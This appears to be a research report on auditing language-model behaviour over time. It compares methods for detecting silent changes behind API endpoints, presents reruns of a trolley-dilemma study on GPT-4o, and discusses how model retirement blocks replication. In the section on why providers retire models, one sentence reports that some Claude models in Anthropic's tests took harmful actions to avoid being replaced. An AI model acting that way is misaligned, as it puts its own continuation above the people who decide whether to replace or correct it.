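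In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints, including all of Perplexity's, gave answers that did not match those of the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the published model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The samples also suggested that Perplexity's answers varied less than they should have, which in a price list would look like unusually firm preferences.

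These failures show that two hosts can give different answers under the same open-weight model name. They don't show a change over time, since each endpoint may have differed from the published model from its first day. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. The researchers say they shared nothing with any of the companies before publication.

Dima and colleagues compare texts more coarsely. They could tell models apart by measuring features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary in large batches of generated reviews and news stories. This method is poorly suited to most audits because the answers they collect are too short to have a measurable tone.

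### Tracking log probabilities

If an endpoint returns logprobs, an auditor can detect much smaller changes with far fewer tokens. Logprob tracking, the method in the 2025 paper by Chauvin and colleagues, uses a prompt that consists of the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, together with the logprobs of the most probable candidates. The auditor sends this request N times in each of two periods. The logprobs fluctuate from call to call because of the numerical noise in the server, so the method compares averages:

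S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens that appeared in any reply, āᵢ is the average logprob of token i in the first period, and b̄ᵢ is its average in the second. If a token is missing from a reply, the method gives it the lowest logprob in that reply, since its true value can't be higher.

Suppose three tokens have average logprobs of −0.70, −0.90 and −3.00 in June and −0.75, −0.85 and −3.20 in July. The differences are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20, so S is 0.10. A permutation test shows whether that is more than chance would produce. The auditor pools the June and July replies, then repeatedly splits them at random into two halves and computes S each time. If the model hasn't changed, the month doesn't affect the replies, so random splits will often give an S of 0.10 or more. If very few do, something has changed. The p-value is the share of splits that reach the observed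 S.

Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models by training them a little further, deleting some of their weights, or adding random noise. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher reading for a changed model than for an unchanged one. Logprob tracking scored 0.92 and model equality testing 0.67, where guessing would score 0.5. Logprob tracking reliably detected the deletion of one in every 1,024 weights, while model equality testing did so only when half the weights were deleted.

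The comparison is somewhat unfair to model equality testing, which Gao and colleagues designed to detect larger alterations. A third method, repeatedly asking the model 100 algebra questions, scored 0.88, and its confidence interval overlaps heavily with that of logprob tracking. Logprob tracking's main advantage over this method may therefore be its lower price.

### Watching ties break

Only 23% of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs. In their 2026 paper, they therefore propose a method that uses only the returned tokens. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens tie for the highest score. At temperature zero, server noise makes the endpoint return sometimes one token and sometimes the other. After a tiny change to the model, the endpoint usually returns only one of them.

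Ties react to a small change in the model just as they do to server noise, and more strongly at low temperatures. If a change raises the score of one of two tied tokens by 0.01, its probability rises from 50% to 50.25% at temperature 1, which nobody could detect without tens of thousands of calls. At temperature 0.01 it rises to 73%, and a few dozen calls would do. In general, if a change shifts the gap between the scores by δ, the squared ratio of signal to sampling noise for one call is

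P(1 − P) × δ²/τ²

where P is the probability of the first token and τ the temperature. At an exact tie P(1 − P) is always 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature falls. Without a tie P(1 − P) shrinks exponentially, faster than 1/τ² grows, and the ratio goes to zero.

Rounding and server noise make exact ties fairly common, though in theory they should almost never happen. To find border inputs, the auditor sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. Three calls expose a perfect tie 75% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints. On most, finding each one took fewer than 1,500 requests. They could not use the method on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because they could not see the first token the model produced.

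The auditor then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. Each later check collects three new answers per input and measures how far the share of each answer has moved from the reference. If two tokens were equally likely and one is now certain, half of the probability has moved, which is a distance of 0.5.

### Access, accuracy and cost

| | Model equality testing | Logprob tracking | Border inputs |
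|---|---|---|---|
| What the endpoint must provide | Text | Logprobs | Visible first token, very low temperature |
| Answers per check | 10 to each of 25 prompts | 10 to one prompt | 3 to each of 5 prompts |
| AUC for small changes | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Published cost per year | $146 | $0.14 | $2.20 |
| Cost with a full check every hour | About $1,460 | About $1.40 | $2.20 |

The published costs are not directly comparable. All three assume OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, but the token counts behind the $146 and $0.14 figures imply one answer per prompt per hour, while the $2.20 for border inputs covers a complete set of 15 answers every hour. The last row adjusts the costs to a common basis. Logprob tracking and border inputs then cost about the same, and either cost is negligible compared with that of running an audit.

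The accuracy figures come from two papers that tested overlapping but different sets of models. The 2026 paper also tested logprob tracking on its own set of models, where border inputs performed slightly worse than logprob tracking. Model equality testing did better at temperature 0 than at temperature 1, but reaching an AUC of 0.88 still cost $67 a year.

### How often do endpoints change?

Chauvin and colleagues applied logprob tracking to 189 endpoints at ten providers in 2025. They sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months, for a combined 42.8 years of observation, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. At that scale, a test with a 5% error rate would have raised nearly 19,000 false alarms. They used a much stricter rule, comparing each day's replies with the next day's and flagging a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent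 average.

Even so, they flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two changes were counted twice because they appeared on both the free and paid endpoints of the same models. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

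Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because the researchers spent more time observing them. If one counts all the endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure as closed and the rest as open-weight, the open-weight ones account for about three quarters of the observation time. On average, they changed about 1.1 times a year each, compared with about 0.3 times for the closed ones. Published weights protect auditors from such changes only if they run the model on their own machines.

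OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no change in 6.9 years of combined observation, which is reassuring but does not prove stability. If each endpoint changed 0.43 times a year on average, one would expect about three changes in that time, but there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none, so the record is compatible with any rate up to 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. The researchers did flag a change to GPT-4o on Azure.

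If changes occur at random at a steady rate of r per year, the probability of at least one in t years is 1 − exp(−rt). For a study of a single endpoint, this gives the following.

| Rate of change | One week | Six months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 a year (all 189 endpoints) | 1.6% | 35% | 58% |
| 2.2 a year (Fireworks) | 4% | 67% | 89% |
| 0.43 a year (highest rate compatible with OpenAI's record) | 0.8% | 19% | 35% |

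An audit that collects all its answers within a week is fairly safe from model changes. If the model behind an endpoint changes at the average rate, a study that queries that endpoint repeatedly over six months has about a one-in-three chance of encountering a change. With nine such endpoints, the chance that at least one changes in that time is 98%.

Tests with border inputs suggest a higher rate. Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and flagged eight as changed. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate from logprob tracking, but with only eight cases the true figure could be from about 1 to 5. The two methods were also applied to different endpoints with different thresholds. One of the eight cases was Together AI's redirect of Mistral-7B, which the company had announced in its changelog. Two others involved a DeepSeek model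 on other hosts. The researchers suspect those hosts also replaced the model, because Together AI had redirected it at about that time, but the similar timing doesn't confirm this.

### What monitoring can miss

Nobody has confirmed what happened in any of these cases except the Mistral redirect. Some of the alarms may be harmless. On one endpoint at the host Chutes, token names changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the company had adjusted how it converts tokens to text. Server noise breaks the ties on border inputs, so a lasting change in traffic could conceivably shift the answers without any change to the model. Chauvin and colleagues counted only shifts that lasted at least four days, to guard against temporary disturbances.

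The strict thresholds probably miss more changes than the false alarms add. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' logprobs moved by one point on average, enough to multiply or divide a probability by 2.7. Much smaller shifts matter in an audit. The chooser with a certainty equivalent of about 9 tokens had a score gap that grew by 1.39 with each extra token of sure payment. A change that shifted the gap by 0.2, which these thresholds could miss, would move its certainty equivalent by 0.14 tokens, and a shift of 1.0 would move it by 0.7 tokens.

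Both cheap methods also use only the first token of the reply to a meaningless prompt, so they would miss a filter that reacts only to questions about money. Chauvin and colleagues argue that almost any realistic change affects the weights or the input and so shows up in that token, which is plausible for quantization or a new system prompt. Even a test with long answers can miss a difference if it uses the wrong prompts. In Gao and colleagues' study, the Fireworks endpoint for Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia passages but failed on programming tasks and general instructions.

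Providers can also make monitoring harder. A company that recognised the monitoring requests could treat them differently, though it would risk embarrassment if anyone found out. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests made through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models. This makes the one-token method more expensive on OpenRouter, though OpenAI still accepted such requests on its own API.

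Finally, an alarm means that the system changed, not necessarily that the model's preferences did. To check the preferences, the auditor has to repeat some of the audit's own questions, which takes more calls. For a single question with one-letter answers, model equality testing amounts to comparing how often an option was chosen before and after. If the share of sure choices at one amount rose from 50% to 70%, comparing 50 answers from before with 50 from after would detect the change only slightly more than half the time.

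## What happened when studies were run again on the same model?

In the best-documented case, a study of moral choice, the same snapshot gave clearly different answers to the same question on three occasions. Published reruns on an unchanged snapshot are rare, and there appear to be none for economic choice tasks.

### The trolley question

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put two dilemmas to two OpenAI models in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. The utilitarian answer to both is "yes", because acting minimizes deaths.

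Pfeffer and colleagues sent each question 1,000 times, with default settings, to gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and to o1-mini, a model that reasons before it answers. They named the dilemma without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" (or push the person), and requested only a Yes or No and the number of people who would die. On the trolley question, o1-mini answered Yes 99.2% of the time and GPT-4o 41.5%. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT was becoming more utilitarian as it became more capable.

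Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, reran the GPT-4o half of the study on 5 March 2026 with the same snapshot, the same wording, default settings and 1,000 calls per dilemma. On 14 March he sent the original questions another 100 times each, along with some reworded versions. The API returned the same snapshot name on both days. He could not rerun the o1-mini half because OpenAI had retired that model by then.

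A moral dilemma doesn't yield a certainty equivalent, but researchers measure the answers in the same way as one row of a price list. They send a fixed question with two permitted answers to a named snapshot many times and record the share of one answer. A server change that shifts the share of Yes answers to the dilemma could also shift the share of choices for the sure payment. The two shifts may differ in size, because a question about killing people probably draws far more refusals than a gamble for 20 tokens.

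| GPT-4o's answers | Original study | 5 March 2026 | 14 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per dilemma | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Trolley: Yes | 41.5% | 30.3% | 14% |
| Trolley: No | 30.7% | 20.7% | 17% |
| Trolley: discussion without a clear answer | 26.1% | 35.3% | 48% |
| Trolley: refusal | 1.7% | 13.7% | 21% |
| Footbridge: Yes | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Footbridge: No | 89.0% | 96.1% | 97% |
| Footbridge: no clear answer or refusal | 11.0% | 3.8% | 3% |

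Random sampling alone would make the shares differ a little. To see how much, one can divide the difference between two shares by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of Yes, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of calls, and p is the share of Yes in all the calls combined. Between the original study and 5 March, the difference is 11.2 percentage points and the standard error is 2.1 points, so z is 5.2. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large would occur less than once in a million comparisons. Between 5 and 14 March, the difference is 16.3 points. The standard error is 4.8 points because the later sample is small, so z is 3.4. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about once in 1,700 comparisons.

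Himmelreich put both dilemmas to four models on both days, which gives eight comparisons. The second result is one of these, and it remains significant after allowing for the number of comparisons. The share of Yes did not clearly change in the other seven, but in several it was so close to 0% or 100% that a moderate shift in the scores would hardly have changed it.

### Mostly a change in refusals

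Most of the change in GPT-4o's results on the trolley question came from replies that gave no usable answer. Their share rose from 27.8% in the original study to 49% on 5 March and 69% on 14 March. Among the clear answers, the share of Yes was 57%, then 59%, then 45%. The last figure is based on only 31 answers, 14 of them Yes, and the drop from 59% could be due to chance (z is about 1.6), so the data don't show that the model's preference about the lever changed.

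In a price list, the effect would depend on how the auditor counts refusals. The earlier chooser takes the sure payment 20%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the time at 8, 9, 10 and 11 tokens. Suppose the model now refuses 40% of all calls, whatever the amount. Dropping the refusals leaves these shares unchanged, but keeping them in the total lowers the shares to 12%, 30%, 48% and 60%, so they pass one half just above 10 tokens instead of at 9. A risk-averse chooser would then look roughly risk neutral, even though only its refusal rate had changed.

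Rewording the question changed GPT-4o's answers more than asking it again later did. On 14 March, Himmelreich also tried a version that described the scenario in full and one that asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. GPT-4o answered Yes 100 times out of 100 to the first and 99 times to the second. Changing "Yes or No" to "No or Yes" left the share of Yes answers at 14%, so the low figure for the original wording is less likely to have been a fluke.

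Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the advisory phrase "Should I", but the version with the full description also contained that phrase and drew no refusals. As printed, both versions that reached 99–100% leave out the request for the number of deaths, so that request may have caused some of the trouble. Some of the evasive replies asked for details of the scenario before giving a number.

A version with the question "Should you pull the lever?" got 38 Yes answers, 59 No answers and only three unclear ones, so removing the refusals doesn't always reveal the same underlying choice.

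### What could explain the drop?

Himmelreich thinks the most likely cause is a change in OpenAI's safety filters or elsewhere in the serving stack. A stricter filter for all models doesn't fit the data well. Between 5 and 14 March, the reasoning model o3's refusal rate went from 12.3% to 12% on the trolley question and from 52.4% to 55% on the footbridge question. GPT-4o gave fewer unclear answers on the footbridge question in 2026 than in the original study, even though that dilemma involves pushing someone to their death. If a filter changed, it must have affected GPT-4o's answers to the trolley question in particular.

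The form of the refusals also suggests that the model wrote most of them itself. A separate filter that read only the question would presumably treat 1,000 identical questions alike. Of the 436 replies on 5 March with refusal language, 299 went on to discuss the dilemma at length. This suggests that something altered the model's scores, such as a new hidden prompt or more heavily quantized weights.

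If the first token decides whether the reply will be a clear answer, a fall in clear answers from 72.2% to 51% at temperature 1 means that the score gap between answering and not answering shrank by about 0.9. The fall from 51% to 31% requires the gap to fall by another 0.8. The numerical noise measured in open-weight models was around 0.1 at the point where two runs diverged, so a busier server is unlikely to explain the shift.

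A hidden prompt could easily have an effect of this size. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked GPT-4o to match the names of AI models with pleasant and unpleasant words. On the public website, it favoured GPT over Claude in 90% of its pairings. Through the API, the figure was 51%, which is effectively no preference. Adding one line to the system prompt telling the model it was ChatGPT raised the figure to 91%. They used an alias for the API tests, so this isn't a rerun of a fixed snapshot.

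The two teams may also have coded replies differently. Himmelreich tried two rules for separating refusals from evasive discussion. One gave 13.7% refusals and the other 43.6%, so the rise in refusals since the original study could be partly due to how refusals were defined. The shares of Yes and No were identical under both rules. He also read the evasive replies and found at most one that could count as a Yes. Pfeffer and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could recode both sets of replies the same way. Coding can't explain the drop between the two days in March, because Himmelreich used the same program for both.

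The z values are valid only if calls are independent, which they would not be if sticky routing, like Anthropic's in 2025, sent many of them to the same faulty server. The true sampling variance would have to be about three times the formula's value to bring the March difference down to the usual threshold of significance, and seven times that value to do the same for the difference from the original study.

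The 5 March session shows no sign of such clustering. Himmelreich divided its 1,000 calls into four blocks of 250 and found between 30.0% and 30.4% Yes in each. Clustering would make the blocks differ more than random draws would, but the 303 Yes answers were split as evenly as possible. Random draws would produce so even a split in fewer than one in 500 sessions, and Himmelreich doesn't explain it.

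Calls could still be independent within a session while the sessions differ from each other, for example if each session reached a different group of servers. The share of Yes answers might then rise and fall from day to day without any lasting change. Three sessions are too few to distinguish this from a one-way decline.

OpenAI's API can return an identifier for the backend configuration that produced each reply. Himmelreich did not record it, so the cause remains unknown. His raw data may still show whether the drop in March was real. He sent the same questions to the alias gpt-4o, which pointed to the same snapshot, but reported only the results for the dated name. The total number of calls implies 1,000 alias calls per question on 5 March and 100 on 14 March. If the alias results show the same drop, sampling error would be a very unlikely explanation.

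### Stable on other questions in 2025

Chauvin and colleagues tracked log probabilities for this same snapshot on OpenAI's own API between June and December 2025 and detected no change. This is consistent with Himmelreich's results. The drop from 30% to 14% happened in March 2026, after the monitoring ended. Himmelreich dates the original study to the second half of 2024, so the earlier change could have happened before June 2025 or after December.

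The monitoring could have missed even a change during those months. Its one-letter prompt would not trigger a filter or hidden instruction about violence or moral advice. Himmelreich's results also imply shifts of only 0.8 to 0.9, which might not have reached the alarm threshold of 1.0 even if they had affected every prompt equally.

A third group also tested the snapshot during this period. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent it the same physics question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. The question asked which of four statements about batteries and light bulbs were correct. Over 6,930 calls at temperature 1, the average score was 0.63 out of 1, with no significant trend. With that many calls, a lasting change of two or three percentage points midway through would probably have shown up. This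 is good evidence of stability because the model was far from certain of the answer, so a small shift in its scores for possible answers could have changed the result. But a question about light bulbs, like the letter "x", would not trigger a safety filter, so the result doesn't rule out changes to one.

Tschisgale and Wulff report daily and weekly cycles that account for 20% of the variance in the ten-call averages, and suggest that heavy demand may make the answers worse. Their figures don't support this well. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so random sampling alone should give averages of ten a variance of 0.26²/10, or 0.0068. That is nearly all of the variance implied by their results, which is about 0.0069. They also tested nearly 90 frequencies separately at the 5% level and found six that passed, when about four would pass by chance.

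Two earlier studies did find differences over time. In one, scores on physics problems differed between two sets of answers produced six weeks apart. In the other, models' performance on radiology questions changed between monthly tests.

### Personality inventories

Psychologists began repeating questionnaires on language models earlier than economists did. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, gave personality tests to seven models at two points in time and found that stability varied. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5's answers to the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, varied markedly over time, except on neuroticism. That study made only about five observations on some scales in the summer of 2023, too few to distinguish a change in the model from the ordinary randomness of its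 answers.

The longest series, by contrast, showed no significant change in average scores, even though OpenAI replaced one snapshot of the model with another during the study. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the Big Five Inventory every two weeks from mid-September 2023 to late January 2024.

This offers only limited reassurance for preference audits. Each personality score is an average of eight to ten items rated from 1 to 5, so shifts on individual items can cancel out. A certainty equivalent also draws on hundreds of answers, but it depends mainly on those for the few amounts near the switching point. The trolley question was similarly sensitive to small shifts, because GPT-4o's responses varied between Yes, No and no answer.

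### Repeated calls are not repeated sessions

Many recent papers report "test-retest reliability", which in psychology means the stability of a person's score when they take the same test on separate occasions. Lin (2027) keeps this definition in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models. Others use the term for repeated calls. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) defines it as consistency across independent runs with the same prompt and settings, and lists silent model updates among the things that can reduce it. But runs made in a single afternoon are unlikely to reveal an update.

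*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested repeated calls by having 31 models answer a survey 20 times as each of the same 30 invented respondents, with a new random seed each time. It computed an intraclass correlation for each model, which is close to 1 when the differences between respondents are much larger than the differences between repeats. The correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, and 23 models matched or exceeded a published figure of 0.78 for human respondents. One run of the survey is therefore fairly representative of 20, but this doesn't show that the models were as stable as people, because people are retested after a real gap in time.

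Agreement between repeated runs also depends on the kind of question. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), two GPT models gave matching results through the API about 99% of the time on school mathematics problems, but only 90% and 96% of the time on a set of moral judgements. It is still unusual to repeat a test after a delay. *GardenBench* (October 2026), which gives models the same prompts at the same time every day, still presented day-to-day consistency as a new notion of reliability.

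### The missing economic rerun

Economic studies often query a model many times but collect the answers in only one period. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had eight models play a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The team collected 1,000 independent answers per model between February and April 2024. These answers measure precisely how the models played in those months, but they can't show whether the same models would have played differently in the summer.

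Mikaelson and colleagues also use "test-retest reliability" to describe variation across separate runs of the same prompt. They measure how much the certainty equivalent would vary if someone repeated the task under the same conditions, so their measure wouldn't include a change on the server from one month to the next.

The trolley results give a rough estimate of how far such a change might move a certainty equivalent. Judging by the clear answers, the score gap between Yes and No moved by only 0.08 between the original study and 5 March. For the chooser whose gap grows by 1.39 with each extra token, that would shift the certainty equivalent by about 0.06 tokens. Between 5 and 14 March the gap moved by 0.57, which would shift the certainty equivalent by about 0.4 tokens, with a standard error of nearly 0.3 tokens because there were few clear answers. A rerun would give a much better estimate,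 and for the token task it takes only 550 short calls per model.

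## What happens to an audit when its model is retired?

Once a provider retires a closed model, people outside the company usually can't rerun an audit of it and can only reanalyze the existing data or study a successor model. Most recent commercial models have stayed available for 12 to 30 months, although Google withdrew one after eight weeks.

### OpenAI's notice periods

OpenAI puts each model in one of three states. An active model is available and has no announced shutdown date. A deprecated model still answers requests, but OpenAI has announced its shutdown date. A model that has been shut down no longer accepts requests through the standard API. OpenAI emails customers who use a deprecated model, and a program can look up the shutdown date through the API.

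OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialized variants, such as versions for chat or coding. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. The company may retire models sooner if safety or compliance requires it.

OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3, which are due to shut down on 11 December 2026, and for GPT-5.1, which is due to shut down on 1 April 2027. But on 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, only three months later. Neither looks like a specialized variant, and OpenAI gives no reason in its list for the shorter notice. An auditor who relied on the six-month minimum would have expected access until at least mid-April.

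### How much time is left for a rerun?

The table below gives lifetimes in full months, counted from the date in the snapshot's name or, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from its release. The end dates come from OpenAI and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the end date is the day Google began sending its requests to another model, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements. The last two columns assume that researchers collect the models' answers three months after release and publish one or two years later.

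| Model | End of access | Lifetime in months | Months left if published after one year | Months left if published after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 | 40 | 25 | 13 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 January 2027 | 29 | 14 | 2 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 14 January 2027 | 21 | 6 | None |
| o3-2025-04-16 | 11 December 2026 | 19 | 4 | None |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 1 December 2026 | 17 | 2 | None |
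| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 December 2026 | 16 | 1 | None |
| gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 | 1 April 2027 | 16 | 1 | None |
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | 30 November 2026 | 14 | None | None |

Bini and colleagues took at least two years to get from the start of their study to a working paper, while Gao, Burtch and colleagues released theirs in the same year that they collected their answers. Peer review in economics often adds more than a year, so a replicator who waits for the journal version may find that the model has been retired.

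The newer OpenAI models in the table have shorter lives than the older ones, but this may not be a steady trend. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo lasted only 15 months, according to OpenAI. The company shut down its older GPT-3 models in January 2024, the year after Horton first circulated the paper that relied on GPT-3.

### Which audited models can researchers still call?

Pfeffer and colleagues' study of moral choice used two OpenAI models, o1-mini and a GPT-4o snapshot. OpenAI shut down o1-mini on 27 October 2025 and is due to shut down the GPT-4o snapshot in January 2027. After that, nobody will be able to rerun any part of the study through the standard API.

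Himmelreich's rerun will soon be in the same position. He tested four models in March 2026, with o3-mini in place of the retired o1-mini. OpenAI scheduled o3-mini for shutdown in October 2026, o3 for December and the GPT-4o snapshot for January 2027, so three of his four models will be unavailable within 11 months of his sessions. More sessions could show whether the drop he found in GPT-4o's Yes answers was day-to-day variation, but researchers can run them only until 14 January.

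The models in Mikaelson and colleagues' risk audit are newer, and researchers could still call the main commercial ones at the start of December 2026. Anthropic doesn't expect to retire Claude Sonnet 5 before 30 June 2027 or Claude Opus 5 before 24 July 2027, though it calls these dates tentative. OpenAI has not announced a retirement date for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Google still serves Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anyone who has downloaded the weights of Qwen3-8B can rerun that part of the audit as long as they have a computer that can run the model.

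### New users lose access first

A provider may close a model to new users while existing customers keep access. This particularly hurts independent replication, because the original auditors can still check their own work but an outside team can't.

On 18 September 2026, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. It said it was not deprecating them, but six weeks later it deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. In the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro has two months left after a one-year publication delay. A new user had effectively no time left, because the restriction came 15 months after the model's release. On Google Cloud, a separate service for businesses, Google blocks new access one month before retirement. OpenAI closed the long-input version of GPT-4 to new users in June 2024, almost a year before shutting it down.

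Fine-tuned models are even harder to replicate. Fine-tuning means training a provider's model further on one's own examples, for instance to make it more cautious with money. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the models they were built from. Since 7 May 2026, it has refused new fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one, and from 6 January 2027 it will refuse them from everyone. An outside team may therefore be unable to repeat the training even while the underlying model is available.

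### Errors at Anthropic, redirects at Google

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and it gave 61 days' notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says in its help pages that it has deprecated most models about a year after their release. Requests to a retired model return an error, so an auditor can't mistake another model's answers for the old one's.

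Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service on Google Cloud set their own retirement dates for Anthropic's models, so they may keep offering a snapshot after Anthropic has withdrawn it. A rerun there would use a different serving stack, which could itself change the result.

Google's *Gemini deprecations* states no minimum notice period. It lists only the earliest dates on which Google might shut a model down, and those dates can change. Google planned to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2026. According to Google's *Vertex AI release notes*, it later changed the date to 16 October and then kept the model until 1 December. Google gave only 11 days' notice before ending Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

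Google defines a shutdown as turning a model off completely, but in the Gemini API it has repeatedly kept the old model's name working and sent its requests to a newer model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began redirecting its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October. Releasebot lists a plan to redirect Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, nine weeks after Argon's general release.

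A model name that includes a date can still be redirected to a different version. Google released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 on 4 April 2025 and pointed that name to a newer version on 6 May.

Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had a certainty equivalent of 9.50 tokens in Mikaelson and colleagues' task. If an earlier audit had found 9.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, rerunning the old script would probably give about the same number and look like a successful replication. If it had found 8, the rerun would make the model seem to have become less risk averse. Both conclusions would be wrong, because the rerun would have measured a different model. Some old scripts may fail instead, because the newer model no longer supports settings such as temperature. Google says requests to retired models also fail on Google Cloud.

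Anthropic has also removed the temperature setting, starting with its API version dated 21 October 2026. Earlier API versions still accept it for Claude models before 4.7. Someone repeating a temperature-zero audit of Claude Opus 4.6 therefore has to request an older API version, and can't apply the same protocol to Claude Opus 5.

### Why providers retire models

Providers mostly cite cost and capacity when they retire or restrict models. Anthropic explains in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number. Google gave capacity as its reason for restricting Gemini 2.5. OpenAI cites declining use, better reliability and a simpler choice for developers as reasons for retiring older models.

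Safety is a smaller part of these explanations. OpenAI describes its newer models as safer, and safety concerns can shorten its notice periods, but it doesn't say that any of the audited models was too dangerous to keep. Anthropic also sees a safety risk in retirement itself, because in its tests some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced when they had no other way to object.

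The cost of serving an old model comes from keeping it available to everyone all the time. Rerunning the token task takes so few calls that a provider could serve them in an afternoon. In principle, the provider could bring an old model back for a few days each year for researchers to do their reruns.

### Stored weights and usable access

In the same 2025 statement, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but that practical ways to preserve access to old models were still needed. The deprecation pages of OpenAI and Google contain no similar promise.

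The commitment means that Anthropic could make a rerun possible later, but until it does, outside researchers can't query the stored model. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement cuts researchers off from models they need for ongoing and comparative studies, and it hopes to make past models public again at some point. It would probably run them on newer hardware and software, perhaps with different hidden prompts or filters.

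Claude Opus 3 is an exception. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its chat website and, on request, through the API. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it intends to grant API access liberally, but it doesn't commit to doing the same for other models.

An auditor should ask for access through the API rather than a chat website, which may add hidden instructions that the original audit didn't have. In Lehr and colleagues' tests, a single added line was enough to shift GPT-4o's answers.

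### What dedicated capacity would give a replicator

OpenAI says developers may sometimes be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity, computing power reserved for one customer. Its deprecations page lists no price or eligible models and refers developers to its sales team. A large company might find this worthwhile, but most academic replicators probably cannot afford it.

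A replicator with access to the retired model could collect new answers from it. They could also ask questions that the original auditors never asked, and whose answers are therefore not in any archive, such as the token task with steps of a tenth of a token. If no other customer shared the servers, batch sizes would depend only on the replicator's own requests, so answers at temperature zero might vary less.

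The replicator would still have no copy of the weights and no view of the serving stack. If the new answers differed from the archived ones, they couldn't tell whether the cause was the reserved servers or a change OpenAI had made before the shutdown. Anyone wanting to check the rerun would need their own contract.

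## Can results from different models be compared over time?

Results from different models are comparable if researchers ask them all the same questions under the same conditions. This is easiest while the old model is available. After it is retired, a new model's answers may differ from the archived ones because the model is different or because the test has changed.

A later study can still test an audit's general claims after the original models are retired. If an audit concluded that language models are risk averse, a newer model that is risk neutral on the same task is a counterexample. It is harder to determine how much preferences have changed between generations.

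### Fifteen OpenAI models

Mikaelson and colleagues gave their 20-token gamble to fifteen OpenAI models from five generations (GPT-4, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6), each in a full, a mini and a nano size. The full-size models moved from clear risk aversion to neutrality. Their certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 and 9.29 for GPT-5.1, and had reached 9.49 by GPT-5.6. A risk-neutral chooser that takes the sure amount on a tie would also score 9.49.

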